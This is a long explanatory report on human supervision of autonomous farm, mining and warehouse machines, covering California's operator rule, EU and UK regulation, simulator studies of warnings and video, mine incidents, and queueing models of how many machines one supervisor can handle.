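All these arrangements assume that the first person to answer can be away from the machine, which California's rule for farm machinery mostly forbids. The state's workplace safety code, quoted in The Mendocino Voice (2026), bars a self-propelled farm machine from moving without "an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". An operator outside the driving seat must be within ten feet of the controls and able to see the machine's path and anyone nearby, and the machine may go no faster than 2 mph, a sixth of the top speed of Deere's current tillage system. A farmer waiting in another field for a phone alert clearly does not comply, and Deere does not include California among the states where it takes orders.

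Manufacturers and growers have tried to change the rule since 2019. The state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board rejected a petition that year, and in 2022 it rejected another from the tractor maker Monarch, which had argued that the wording was ambiguous. In the board's *Proposed Petition Decision*, Cal/OSHA, the state's safety agency, replies that the rule covers self-driving tractors even though it does not mention them.

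An exception covers empty fields, but its status is a little uncertain. According to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA’s plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*, a Cal/OSHA memo allows driverless tractors when no workers are in the zone of danger. Mendocino County's agricultural commissioner similarly reads the law to mean that a field with no employees in it is not a place of employment, so Cal/OSHA has no jurisdiction there. The Mendocino Voice reported on 31 August 2026 that Cal/OSHA had not confirmed her reading. At the vineyard the Voice visited, a person in the field controls six robots that treat vines with ultraviolet light at night.

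The rule has not changed. An advisory committee of manufacturers, growers, unions, officials and engineers met three times, most recently in August 2025, but by the end of August 2026 the board had given no formal notice of a new rule. In September, AG Information Network of the West's *Farm Bureau Weighs In as California Legislative Session Ends* (2026) still called driverless farm equipment "unfinished business".

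European law is about to become more favourable to remote supervision. The current law, the Machinery Directive of 2006, was written before driverless tractors were on sale. Lowenberg-DeBoer, Behrendt and colleagues (2021), in *Lessons to be learned in adoption of autonomous equipment for field crops*, found that many EU countries took the directive's idea of a driver in control to mean a supervisor on site. The researchers thought the idea could also cover a person elsewhere who checks the machine now and then. The design standard that Germany used, a version of ISO 18497, also restricted who could start the machine, for example to an operator on site, and required the machine to shut down if it lost contact with the operator.

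A new Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive. Most of the regulation starts to apply on 20 January 2027, and machinery that reaches the market before then must still meet the directive (Baker McKenzie, 2025). Mondo Macchina's *Agricultural machinery, the novelties of EU regulation* lists a "supervisory function" among the new safety requirements. Under the official text (European Union, 2026), this function lets a supervisor receive information from an autonomous machine remotely. The supervisor may stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, but only while able to see it and its working area, directly or through something like a camera. If the function is switched off, the machine must not run.

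A farmer with live video could plausibly meet that requirement from home. It is less clear whether the farmer could tell the tractor to go round a rock and resume work, because the list of permitted actions is short. The regulation covers how manufacturers design machines but doesn't govern how farms staff them, so national workplace laws can still require someone to be present. Separate European rules cover the approval of tractors as vehicles.

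Britain has kept the regulations that put the 2006 directive into British law, and has not adopted a rule like California's. Researchers and manufacturers began work on a code of practice at Harper Adams University in 2019, and the British Standards Institution published one for driverless farm and horticultural machines, BS 8646, in 2023. The code is guidance, so farms still have the same general legal duty to keep workers and the public safe. A farmer who wants to leave a tractor working unattended must be able to justify that decision with a risk assessment.

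Western Australia has regulated its mines in much the same way. Its 2015 code of practice is not law either, but a court can admit it as evidence of what people in the industry knew about a risk and how to manage it. Under the code, as Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues summarise it, mines should train and supervise their staff, keep people and manned vehicles away from the autonomous machines as far as possible, and provide for manual control in an emergency. The code does not require a supervisor on site, and one person can oversee several trucks remotely.

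ISO 17757, the international safety standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, mainly covers the machine, the control system and the communications between them, including the means of stopping a machine remotely. It also gives guidance on safe use, but it doesn't limit the number of trucks per controller. A mine that follows both documents must therefore still work out how many controllers it needs.

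### The safety case for someone on site

A remote supervisor mostly deals with problems that the machine has detected, while someone standing in the field can also see the ones it has missed. Neither the Wilpinjong dozer nor the stray drill rig detected the hazard, so no reviewer would have received a picture. Workers on the ground had to raise the alarm about the rig.

According to Agri-Pulse, California's rule dates from the 1970s and was meant to prevent rollovers and stop drivers from jumping off moving machines, both of which had killed and injured field workers. Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues link it to harvesting machines that followed a furrow while people walked ahead or alongside, cutting vegetables and putting them on a conveyor belt. An operator who can reach the controls is an obvious precaution when people work that close to a machine, but the argument for one is much weaker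 when a tractor is tilling an empty 100-hectare field at night.

A mine can do without an on-site supervisor for each truck partly because it controls who comes in. Farms usually cannot control access, and in England a public footpath may cross the field. Fencing is possible but expensive. Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues priced deer fencing for a four-hectare field at about £9,070, including a gate. Fencing the smallest farm they considered, at 66 hectares, would cost about £136,050 and more than triple the farm's investment in autonomous crop production.

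Farm groups reply that the rule keeps drivers in danger, because they can be crushed if the tractor rolls over and can breathe in pesticide while spraying. They also ask why similar machines may work without a rider in California's parks and along its roadsides. Both points are fair, but the first is only about the driver's safety and doesn't show that a driverless tractor is safe for somebody on foot in the next row.

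There is too little injury data to settle this yet. The California committee found almost none for autonomous tractors anywhere, largely because accident reports do not distinguish them from ordinary tractors. Unions asked for data from California farms, but Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the committee, told The Mendocino Voice that nobody could legally collect it because the rule forbids the unsupervised work that would produce it.

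The deadlock is not quite complete. A company can apply for an experimental variance, permission to test outside the rule, and Monarch obtained one. The board cited that trial as the evidence it was waiting for, but in November 2025 Monarch filed layoff notices for 97 workers. Farms in 47 other states can also run Deere's tractors and could record near misses if anyone required it.

Agri-Pulse reports that the agency's staff have suggested three possible rules. The first would allow only light, slow machines near people. The second would require a safety driver or an observer during testing. The third would make Cal/OSHA approve each machine before sale and require prompt reports of accidents and near misses. Several companies and investors preferred a fourth option, which is to do nothing for now. The reporting requirement would do the most to fill the gap in the evidence, and the state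 could adopt it without the approval process, which the industry fears would take years.

### What supervision costs

Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues estimated how much a supervision rule would add to the cost of growing wheat. They used a linear programming model, which searches for the most profitable combination of crops, labour and machines within a farm's limits. The model represents an arable farm in the English West Midlands and draws on Hands Free Hectare, a Harper Adams project that grew wheat and barley with driverless machines. They ran the model for four farm sizes, from 66 to 500 hectares, and three levels of supervision.

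At the lowest level of supervision, a person spends 10% of the machines' field time supervising them. At 50%, the supervisor has to stay in the field but can do other work half the time, and at 100%, the machines take all of the supervisor's attention. Even at 100%, the 500-hectare farm saved about £11 a ton on growing wheat compared with using ordinary tractors, but the smallest farm's costs were higher.

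Large farms cope better because the model assumes one person can supervise every robot on the farm at once. If the supervisor earns w an hour and spends a share s of the time supervising n robots, each robot-hour costs sw/n in supervision. At an assumed wage of £15, raising s from 10% to 100% adds £13.50 per robot-hour on a farm with one robot and £4.50 on a farm with three. A rule meant to protect workers could therefore encourage farms to grow, which is probably unintended.

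Higher yields would not remove this effect. Small robots might compact the soil less than heavy tractors, though nobody had tested this in the field. If yields rose by 10% as a result, wheat under full supervision would cost £152 a ton on the smallest farm and £109 on the largest.

The 10% figure is an assumption from the group's earlier work that commercial farms have yet to confirm. The model also only goes up to 500 hectares, while the Midwestern owner-operators Hindman describes have 3,000 to 5,000 acres (roughly 1,200 to 2,000 hectares). The researchers leave open whether very large farms would do better with smart machines that still carry an operator.

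In their follow-up, *Economically optimal farmer supervision of crop robots*, Maritan, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues (2022) used the same Harper Adams model to estimate how much supervision a farmer would choose if no law required any. They compared four scenarios, in which the robots needed different amounts of human help, with two baseline scenarios to find when a farm would do better to move its supervisor from a remote location to the field. The most profitable level of supervision ranged from 13% to 85% of the machines' field time, depending on how many interventions the work needed, where the supervisor was and how many robots were running.

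A simple calculation, separate from their model, shows why those three things matter. Suppose each of n robots needs k visits an hour, each visit takes r hours of work, and the round trip takes t hours. A remote supervisor then spends nk(r + t) hours on visits for every hour the robots are in the field. Once that exceeds one, a single person cannot keep up from a distance and is better off staying in the field.

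If each visit takes five minutes of work and a 20-minute round trip, a supervisor can make at most 2.4 visits an hour. One robot would reach that limit by stopping every 25 minutes, and three robots would reach it if each stopped every 75 minutes. It makes sense for the supervisor to move to the field before stops become that frequent, because a robot also stands idle while the supervisor travels to it. Only stops that need a visit count towards k, so every stop that a reviewer or a farmer can clear by phone makes remote supervision more practical.

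Maritan and colleagues conclude that the optimum is substantially below the 100% that California and the EU required. This is clearly true when the optimum is 13%, but at 85% the difference is small, and a farmer with robots that unreliable would be in the field most of the day even without a law. Their advice that manufacturers put reliability first follows from this.

The result is less decisive for regulators because the model finds the level of supervision that earns the farm the most, and the farm may not bear the whole cost if a tractor injures a walker. That level can therefore be too low for everyone else. The size of the shortfall depends on how often an on-site supervisor would prevent an injury, a number California's committee could not find.

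## What must the supervisor see and hear to judge a call?

A driver in a cab picks up a lot of information without looking for it. *Assessment of Warning Modalities for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines* (Ezeagba, 2025) gives the example of a combine harvester, whose threshing unit sounds different as more crop goes in, so the operator can hear an overload. An odd engine noise can reveal a fault, and the view through the window shows whether the ground is wet.

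A remote supervisor can see and hear only what engineers have fitted sensors, cameras or microphones to capture and found room for on a screen. *Determining the Importance of Real-Time Visual Information for the Remote Supervision* (Panfilov, 2017) reports that John Deere concluded, after more than two decades of research, that a truly autonomous machine would need sensors for everything a farmer sees, hears and feels. Cameras can also show things a driver rarely sees, such as a close view of the spray nozzles. But designers decide what to transmit long before a fault occurs, and a remote supervisor can't look out of the cab to check something they left out.

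Researchers at the University of Manitoba in Canada have run a series of experiments with simulated crop sprayers on how to replace these cues. For *Design of an interface for remotely supervised autonomous agricultural sprayers*, Edet (2021) interviewed designers of automated systems, who had considered four places for the supervisor: in the field, close to it, in the farm office or off the farm. Edet judged close to the field the most practical position. A supervisor there may still hear the tractor, while one in the office depends entirely on the interface.

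### Getting the supervisor's attention

*Perception of bimodal warning cues during remote supervision of autonomous agricultural machines* (Ezeagba, Glazebrook and Mann, 2025) compared a visual alert paired with a sound to a visual alert paired with a vibrating wristband. The 25 participants were 18 to 35 years old, and 14 had farming experience. They sat in a tractor cab in a laboratory and searched the internet for answers to farming questions while a simulated sprayer ran on a second monitor. Errors appeared at random intervals, and participants pressed a button when they noticed the warning. They did the task once in a fairly quiet cab and once with a recording of a combine playing at 78 decibels.

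Participants took about 2.46 seconds to respond to the vibration warning and 2.49 seconds to the sound warning. The gap was 34 milliseconds in the quiet cab and 36 in the noisy one. The researchers report a significant difference only in the quiet cab, which is hard to reconcile with two nearly identical gaps. A tractor moving at 10 km/h covers only about ten centimetres during either gap. Eye-tracking data, usable for 16 people, showed no significant difference in how quickly they looked at the alert. However, 76% of participants recommended the vibration warning.

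A later experiment in Ezeagba's thesis found the opposite. In it, 25 people without farming experience and five farmers supervised two simulated cultivators and a planter, with tractor noise throughout. The non-farmers responded to the sound warning in 5.3 seconds and to the vibration warning in 6.0 seconds. The farmers also responded faster to sound on average, but five people are too few to show much. The vibration now came from a strap around the waist, and the machines and interface had also changed, so it is unclear what reversed the result. A manufacturer would have to test its own equipment before choosing between sound and vibration.

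The choice matters most for faults that don't stop the machine, such as a blocked nozzle that leaves a strip of crop unsprayed. Once a tractor has stopped itself, 0.7 seconds is trivial compared with the 23 seconds Deere's reviewers took to clear a false stop in 2022.

The supervisor also has to understand the warning. Ezeagba tested this with two further groups of 25, using one type of warning at a time. The first group had to say which part of the sprayer a warning was about and whether that part was working normally. They were right in 145 of 150 cases with visual warnings, 130 with sounds and 114 with vibrations. The second group had to judge how urgent a problem was. They were right 89% of the time with visual warnings, 62% with sounds and 50% with vibrations, and they were more than three seconds faster with the visual ones.

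These results do not show that visual warnings are better than audible ones in general. The visual warnings were coloured letters (N for nozzle, B for boom and T for tank), while the sounds and vibrations spelled the same letters in Morse code, which takes practice to read. A recorded voice saying "nozzle blocked" might have done much better, but Ezeagba did not test one. The safer conclusion is that a warning should name the problem in a form the supervisor already knows.

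### Does live video help?

Contrary to Panfilov's expectation, people supervising a simulated sprayer caught fewer faults with live video (84.2%) than without it (93.3%). The 17 participants had two screens. One showed dials and symbols for readings such as speed, boom height and tank level. The other showed footage from four cameras in half of the trials and was unused in the rest. Eight years later, in *Assessment of Interface for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, Nunoo (2025) ran a similar comparison at the same university with 20 people, who did better with video.

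| | Panfilov | Nunoo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 17, five with farming experience | 20, none with farming experience |
| Pace | Five or six faults in about two minutes | Eight faults in about ten minutes |
| How a fault appeared | Mostly a needle entering a red zone on a dial | An indicator turning red, plus a notification bar |
| Task | Spot the fault and mark it on paper | Click, then choose the fault from a list |
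| Correct with video | 84.2% | 93.8% (150 of 160) |
| Correct without video | 93.3% | 78.8% (126 of 160) |

Nunoo describes the result as consistent with earlier work by Panfilov and his adviser Danny Mann, but on accuracy the two experiments clearly disagree.

The different tasks could explain why. Panfilov's participants had to search about ten dials for a needle in the wrong place, with a new fault every 20 to 25 seconds. Watching the video took time away from the dials, and they missed more faults on the small dials than on the large ones. By the end of the session, they had learned to spend about 70% of their time on the indicator screen. In Nunoo's experiment, a red indicator and a notification bar alerted participants to each fault, so they didn't have to search for it. Faults came over a minute apart on average, and the main difficulty was naming them correctly. Participants could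 use the video to check their answer, and their response times were about three seconds with or without it.

If this explanation is right, video hinders supervisors when they are looking for a problem and helps when they are diagnosing one. Answering a call from a stopped machine is a diagnosis task, so Nunoo's result would be more relevant. However, neither researcher varied the pace or the type of indicator within one experiment, so the explanation is untested.

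Nunoo's result has other limitations. Cameras on the boom cannot show how full a tank is, so they could have helped directly with only some of the faults. The version "without video" also had a live view of the field ahead, so the experiment measured the value of two extra views. The statistical test treated all 320 answers as independent, although each person gave 16. If a few people made most of the 34 mistakes in the no-video trials, the evidence is weaker than the test implies.

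Panfilov also simulated failed sensors by showing some faults only on video. Participants noticed 35% of the blocked nozzles, 27% of the wrong speeds, 3% of the wrong boom heights and none of the deviations from the path. At least in this set-up, live video was a poor backup for a broken sensor. One participant said that speed, path and boom height were hard to judge from the video because the cameras were moving.

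All of Panfilov's participants still thought a supervisor should have video, and 82% preferred to call it up when needed. In Nunoo's experiment, 75% wanted it on demand. More than half of Panfilov's participants said that video made them more confident, yet the confidence ratings they gave the indicators after each trial averaged 81% with video and 87% without. On-demand video seems a sensible compromise, but neither experiment tested it, because video was either on or off for the whole trial.

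### How far the simulator results reach

The Manitoba participants were mostly young adults, and few had run a sprayer. They also knew to expect faults. In Panfilov's experiment, a person saw well over a hundred faults in about 48 minutes of trials, while a supervisor of reliable machines may wait hours for one. Experiments this short cannot measure how well someone judges the first call after hours of waiting.

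Nunoo's participants watched recorded footage, so they saw no frozen pictures or delays. Nunoo cites tests by Green and colleagues in which the delay grew markedly as video resolution increased. A one-second delay hardly matters if the tractor has stopped for a rock, but it matters more if the object is a dog or the supervisor has just told the tractor to move.

In every Manitoba experiment, people had to notice or identify a problem with the machine, such as a blocked nozzle or a low tank. The biggest gap is that nobody had to look at something in front of a stopped tractor and decide whether it was safe to continue, as Deere's reviewers and a mine's controllers must. The experiments are therefore useful for designing alerts, but they provide little evidence of how often a person would mistake a rock for a tumbleweed.

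### In a mine, nobody has the whole picture

A mine's controller can see the traffic plan, which shows where each truck is going, which stretch of road it has reserved and what speed limit applies. The field crew can see the road, so they know when the water cart has just been past or a rock has fallen off a truck. The excavator operator knows where the next truck needs to stop. Researchers call this distributed situation awareness, meaning that the knowledge needed to run the site safely is spread over several people and machines. Haight and Burgess-Limerick list it among the new ways an automated mine can fail.

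The arrangement works as long as the controller and the crew tell each other what they know in time. When a truck stops on a wet ramp, the controller needs the crew's report on the surface, and the crew needs to know which trucks the controller is about to send down. If either message is late, both can make reasonable decisions that are wrong for the site as a whole.

The screens in manned vehicles that show the trucks' planned paths help close this gap, but drivers can misread them or look at them at the wrong moment. In 18 of the 53 Western Australian truck incidents that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed, a manned vehicle entered a driverless truck's path, and seven of these ended in a collision. In March 2016, a water-cart driver saw a truck on the screen and decided there was room to carry on. The truck braked, its wheels locked and the two collided. In June 2019, a light tower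 was shining into another water cart's windscreen at night, so the driver relied on the map, misread the truck's position and stopped three metres from it. In December 2014, a light vehicle came within about four metres of a truck while its driver was looking at the screen, which was mounted between the front seats.

The driver in the 2014 case was looking at the display when the danger was outside the windscreen, so more information would not have helped. A spoken warning might have been better, since a driver can hear one while watching the road, but it is unclear from the incident reports whether it would have worked.

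The control room also has information gaps. Codoceo-Contreras, Hassall and Lynas, in *Assessing Situation Awareness In Automated Mining Systems To Improve Safety And Productivity*, studied an underground mine in Australia that began automating its loaders in 2022. They interviewed ten people, including five control-room operators, and observed the work for three days. World Mining Congress' *Technical Program Introduction* (2026) includes the topic in the safety sessions for its June 2026 meeting in Lima.

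The operators had camera views, live data from the loaders and visual alarms, including traffic-light symbols. They had no audible alarms and could no longer hear the loader or feel it vibrate, so an operator looking at the wrong screen could miss an alarm. One operator said it was hard to keep the tyres from slipping, which damages them, because the road was not clear enough on the screen. The mine added a camera at the back of the loader. The Wi-Fi often dropped out during the researchers' visit, which stopped the operators from working consistently.

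Operators filled some of the gaps by talking to the dispatcher, the supervisor and each other. Shift handovers were an important source of information, but they were short, and operators differed in how they passed on what the next shift needed, though all of them had that information. If one operator doesn't mention that a camera has been getting dusty or that part of a tunnel is slippery, the next has to discover it. The operators also felt isolated from the crew underground, who worked a different shift pattern. They mostly spoke to the crew only when a task required it, such as cleaning a camera or refuelling a loader.

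These findings come from ten interviews at a single mine, so they cannot show how common silent control rooms are. The researchers did not measure whether the missing sounds led to more mistakes. The Manitoba experiments suggest that sound can help get a person's attention, but no participant was supervising a loader through an unreliable connection.

### The Wilpinjong collision

The 2019 dozer collision at Wilpinjong shows what can happen when a supervisor has to notice a danger without being called. A trainee was supervising three semi-autonomous dozers from a remote station. While the trainee was trying to find the cause of a fault in one dozer, another reversed towards a manned excavator. The trainee could see the excavator only in a small side view.

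The dozer did not call for help, because its software had not detected the excavator. The only call came from the machine with the fault, and the trainee responded to it as the system's designers intended.

Reversing at 7 km/h, the dozer covers almost two metres a second. If the excavator became recognisable in the side view at an assumed distance of 40 metres, the trainee would have had about 20 seconds to notice it, understand what was about to happen and stop the dozer. If understanding and stopping took five seconds, the trainee would have needed to check that small picture at least every 15 seconds while working on a fault elsewhere. An experienced operator might manage this for a few minutes, but a mine should not depend on anyone doing it all day.

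The excavator's operator probably had a better view of the dozer than anyone in the control room, but could not stop it from the cab unless the mine had provided a way to do so. The trainee could stop the dozer but had only a small picture to judge from.

A larger side view would have made the excavator easier to see, but the trainee would still have had to look at that view. The alarm and automatic stop that the mine added afterwards are a stronger remedy because they don't rely on the supervisor looking at the right picture at the right time, but they still need a working signal from the excavator.

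### What an escalation message should contain

When a machine detects a problem, its message has to give the supervisor as much as possible of what they would learn by walking up to the machine. A useful message from a stopped tractor might read: "Tractor 2 stopped at 14:06 in the north field. Unknown object nine metres ahead, about knee height. Rear camera dirty. If you approve, the tractor will pass on the left at 4 km/h." It would include a recent picture and a button for live video. The wording and figures are invented, and the strength of the evidence for including each part varies.

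| Part of the message | Support |
|---|---|
| The problem, named in plain words or a familiar symbol | Simulator tests, though the alternatives were in Morse code |
| Its urgency, shown by colour | Simulator test with 25 people |
| A sound or vibration as well as a visual alert | Simulator tests, which conflict on which works better |
| Live video on demand | Participants' preference, while tests of constant video conflict |
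| A view all round the machine | Panfilov's advice to designers |
| Nearby people and vehicles, and their planned paths | Lessons from mine incidents |
| The state of the ground, from someone who can see it | Lessons from mine incidents |
| The time of the picture, and what the machine will do if approved | Reasoning from how calls work |

The evidence for the lower half of the table is weaker, but that half is no less important. Incidents show that people lacked a piece of information at a bad moment, but not that a message containing it would have prevented the accident, because the person might not have read it in time. Haight and Burgess-Limerick still list simulator testing of mining interfaces among the research needed.

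A longer message also takes longer to read. If the supervisor has to look through eight items to find out whether a person is in front of the tractor, the message has failed, even if every item is correct. The object and the picture should probably come first, with the rest a click away. The time the picture was taken should appear next to it. Someone walking at a normal pace can cover 40 metres in half a minute, so a field that was empty when the tractor stopped may not be empty when the supervisor approves the restart.

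The message should also list what the machine cannot currently detect. An empty map looks the same whether nobody is there or a nearby vehicle has stopped sending its position. If a control system lists an excavator as on shift but has lost its signal, it could show the excavator's last known position with a warning that it is out of date. The supervisor would then know to radio the excavator's operator before letting a dozer reverse.

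## How many machines can one person supervise?

One person can supervise about 25 haul trucks, but only three or four bulldozers or underground loaders. The number depends mainly on how long a machine works before it needs help and how long the help takes. A formula turns these two times into a maximum, but if a mine staffed to that maximum, trucks would sit idle waiting for help.

### The fan-out formula

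The formula comes from two computer scientists at Brigham Young University in the early 2000s. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. If NT is the neglect time and IT the interaction time, that share is IT / (NT + IT). Fan-out (FO) is one divided by the share:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1.

Suppose a truck runs for 60 minutes between calls and each call takes 2 minutes. The truck takes up 2 of every 62 minutes, or 3.2% of the supervisor's time, so the fan-out is 31 trucks per supervisor. At any moment the supervisor is helping one truck while the other 30 work, and the next call comes just as the last one ends.

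A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. If the trucks drove at half speed and called for help half as often, fan-out would rise to 61, but those 61 trucks would haul no more than the smaller fleet did at full speed.

Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction time into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what to do and turning the plan into commands. They expect the first two steps to take longer as the fleet grows. For example, a call that takes 2 minutes for someone supervising five trucks might take 3 for someone supervising thirty. They think regaining context after switching robots probably limits fan-out more than anything else.

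A supervisor's thinking is hard to time directly, so Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measure how long robots stay active and how many a person can keep going, then calculate the interaction effort from the formula. If a supervisor could keep only 21 of the 60-minute trucks going, the true interaction time would be 60/20, or 3 minutes.

### How long do the machines wait?

One supervisor can handle the formula's 31 trucks only if their calls never overlap. Real trucks call at irregular times, so some have to queue. The simplest model has one supervisor and N machines, with running times averaging 60 minutes and calls averaging 2 minutes, both exponentially distributed. In this model, a truck that has run for 50 minutes is no more likely to call in the next minute than one that has just restarted, and most calls are short but a few are long.

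Let Pₖ be the share of time for which exactly k machines are stopped. The other N − k machines each call once an hour on average, so new stops occur at a rate of (N − k)/60 a minute. The supervisor clears stops at a rate of 1/2 a minute. Over a long shift, the number of stopped machines rises from k to k + 1 as often as it falls back, so

Pₖ₊₁ × 1/2 = Pₖ × (N − k)/60, which gives Pₖ₊₁ = Pₖ × (N − k)/30.

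All the shares must add up to one. For 25 machines, this means that

P₀ × (1 + 25/30 + (25 × 24)/30² + …) = 1.

The sum in brackets is 4.08, so P₀ is 0.245. The supervisor is idle 24.5% of the time, when no machine needs help, and busy the other 75.5%.

A supervisor who is busy 75.5% of the time and spends 2 minutes on each call completes 0.377 calls a minute. With 25 trucks, that is one call per truck every 66.3 minutes on average. The truck runs for 60 of those minutes, so the average stop lasts 6.3 minutes, with 4.3 minutes of waiting and 2 minutes of help. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

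| Machines | Supervisor busy | Average stop (minutes) | Waiting time within the stop (minutes) | Machines running on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 2.8 | 0.8 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 62% | 4.5 | 2.5 | 18.6 |
| 25 | 75% | 6.3 | 4.3 | 22.6 |
| 31 | 89% | 9.9 | 7.9 | 26.6 |
| 40 | 99% | 21.2 | 19.2 | 29.6 |

At the fan-out of 31 trucks, a truck waits about 8 minutes for 2 minutes of help. The supervisor can handle at most 30 calls an hour, so no more than 30 trucks can be running on average, however many the mine buys. Going from 25 trucks to 31 keeps only four more running, and adding another nine keeps only three more running.

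Fan-out is therefore an upper limit, and the right staffing level depends on what an idle machine costs. If two supervisors split the 31 trucks, an average of 29.3 would be running instead of 26.6. Keeping nearly three more 300-tonne trucks running is surely worth more to a mine than a controller's wage. A warehouse operator with cheap robots might prefer to let a few wait.

The model assumes an ideal supervisor who does nothing but answer calls, never tires and notices every stop immediately. It also assumes that machines stop independently, so it underestimates the wait when one event stops several at once.

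### Stops that nobody notices

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added a waiting time, WT, to the formula:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

Wait time (WT) includes the time a vehicle spends in the queue and the time when the operator has not realised that it needs attention. In an experiment to measure both, 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones in two 30-minute sessions. Unexpected events required a new plan seven times in the easier session and 13 times in the harder one. Each participant used one of four displays, which ranged from a table of times to a system that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

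Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting, 63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. These waits averaged 264 seconds, while waits in a queue averaged 35 seconds. In the harder session, including all the waits in the estimate lowered the number of drones one person could supervise by 36% with the most automated display and by up to 67% with the others.

One display highlighted busy periods up to 15 minutes ahead and suggested changes to the schedule, but participants became so absorbed in fixing future conflicts that they neglected drones that needed immediate attention. A mine could have the same problem if a controller's screen mixed forecasts of congestion with calls from trucks that had already stopped.

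The percentages are rough because only three people used each display, and planning an air attack is very different from approving a truck's restart. But the effect could also be large in a mine. If the truck supervisor sat idle for an average of one minute before noticing each stop, each call would take 3 minutes instead of 2, and fan-out would fall from 31 to 21.

However, the corrected formula overstates how much queues reduce fan-out. With the average wait for 25 trucks, it gives a fan-out below 11, but the supervisor in the queueing model keeps 22.6 trucks running. While one truck waits, the supervisor is helping another, so the wait doesn't waste the supervisor's time. The correction makes more sense for unnoticed stops, because Cummings and Mitchell counted these only when the operator was doing nothing else.

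They also cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the truck example, a supervisor passes that point at 23 machines, well short of 31. In *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision*, Wong and Seet (2017) conclude from earlier experiments that the number of robots typically affects a supervisor's workload more than any other factor. In one of those experiments, people inspected a mapped area with two, four or eight robots, and their workload rose significantly at eight.

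### Ratios from working sites

The highest mining figure comes from a supplier. Anthony Cook of Modular, a Komatsu company that makes fleet-management software, said in 2018 that a good operator can typically run up to 30 trucks, according to Equipment World. The other mining figures in the table come from Haight and Burgess-Limerick's *Global Mining Automation Experience*. The vineyard is the one The Mendocino Voice visited.

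| Machine | Machines per person | Who gives the figure | The person's part of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haul truck | Up to 30 | Supplier | Monitor the trucks and talk to staff in the pit |
| Haul truck | About 25 | Interviewed controller | Answer calls and plan the trucks' work |
| Dozer | Up to 4 | Researchers who watched it in use | Make the first push, then reconnect at intervals |
| Blast-hole drill | 3 | Researchers who saw the workstation | Use controls copied from the drill's cab |
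| Underground loader | 3, although 4 is possible | Production crews | Fill every bucket by teleoperation |
| Vineyard robot | 6 | Newspaper that visited | Control the robots from within the field |

The two truck figures are close, but neither includes all the work. Cook's figure of 30 trucks applies once the mine has entered its digging and dumping points in the system. The interviewed controller handled 25 trucks with a builder, who maintains the virtual model of the mine. Counting both people, that is 12.5 trucks per person, not including the field crew.

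The controller described the job as "constant just churn". With the assumed times, 25 trucks would need about 45 minutes of help an hour, leaving 15 minutes for planning, radio calls and everything else. Real trucks probably call less than once an hour or need less than 2 minutes of help each time, but mines do not publish either figure.

One person can supervise fewer loaders because each loader needs a person on every trip. Suppose a loader takes 5 minutes to drive to the dump and back, and the operator takes 90 seconds to fill the bucket. These times give a fan-out of 4.3. In the queueing model, the operator is busy 62% of the time with three loaders, which is under the 70% limit, and 76% with four, which is over it. Crews at the Northparkes mine found that one person could control four loaders but that it was too tiring, and they judged three to be best.

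Some crews gave each operator three loaders, while others let any of the three operators on shift take any loader. Sharing should shorten waits, since a loader never waits for one operator while another is free, but an operator who takes over an unfamiliar loader needs longer to understand its situation.

Dozers also need regular teleoperation. If a dozer made twelve passes on its own in 15 minutes and the operator then spent 5 minutes on the first push of the next set and any faults (both times are assumed), one operator could run four dozers, a fan-out of four. At the mine that Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe, operators trained with two dozers and gradually worked up to four.

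Travel has an even larger effect. If the supervisor had to make a 20-minute round trip for 5 minutes of work on each call, a machine that ran for an hour between calls would have a fan-out of only 3.4. Even if only one call in ten needed such a visit, the average call would take 4.3 minutes and fan-out would fall from 31 to 15. Mines can report high ratios partly because the field crew makes these visits, while a farmer who works alone has to both supervise the machines and make the visits.

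One person can supervise many machines that call often if each call is short. If the warehouse robot that handles 1,000 items an hour and fails on 2% of them sends each failure to a remote worker, it calls every 3 minutes, twenty times as often as the truck. If each answer takes 5 seconds, fan-out is 37. But a person with 37 such robots would have to judge a new picture every 5 seconds for the whole shift, so the sustainable number is clearly lower. These times are assumed.

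Halving either the length of each call or the number of calls raises the trucks' fan-out to 61. With 25 trucks, either change leaves the supervisor busy 41% of the time. The average stop lasts 1.6 minutes with shorter calls and 3.2 minutes with fewer calls. To get stopped trucks moving again quickly, a mine may therefore gain more from a better screen that shortens calls than from better trucks that call less often.

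These ratios show what sites do, but not whether it is safe. A report from MSHRAC, a committee that advises the US government on mining safety research, recommends work on limits for remote operators, including the maximum number of alarms and decisions a person can reasonably handle.

### Which machine gets help first?

When several machines are stopped, somebody has to choose which one to help. Olsen and Goodrich discuss a few simple methods. The interface can show each robot in turn, which takes no effort but may leave the most urgent one waiting. The supervisor can look through all of them, which takes longer as the fleet grows. Or software can rank the robots by need and present the top one, which works only if the measure of need is good. If the ranking is based on lack of progress, a robot with a broken wheel will keep returning to the top of the list, even though the supervisor can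 do nothing for it.

Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, trained software to copy the supervisor's own choices. A person first manages four robots, few enough to watch at once, and takes over whichever one seems to need it most. A small neural network learns to give each robot a score based on its current state. The model's probability that the person will choose robot i is

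e^(score of i) divided by the sum of e^(score) over all the robots.

If three robots have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities that the person will choose them are 67%, 24% and 9%. Training adjusts the network until its probabilities fit the person's actual choices. The software can then score twelve robots at once and switch the person to the highest-scoring one.

Comparing the robots matters because a supervisor may pass over one that needs help to assist another that needs it more. In tests with a simulated supervisor, the software's choice of robot matched the supervisor's true preferences 79% of the time. A simpler model, which treated every robot the supervisor passed over as not needing help, matched them only 32% of the time.

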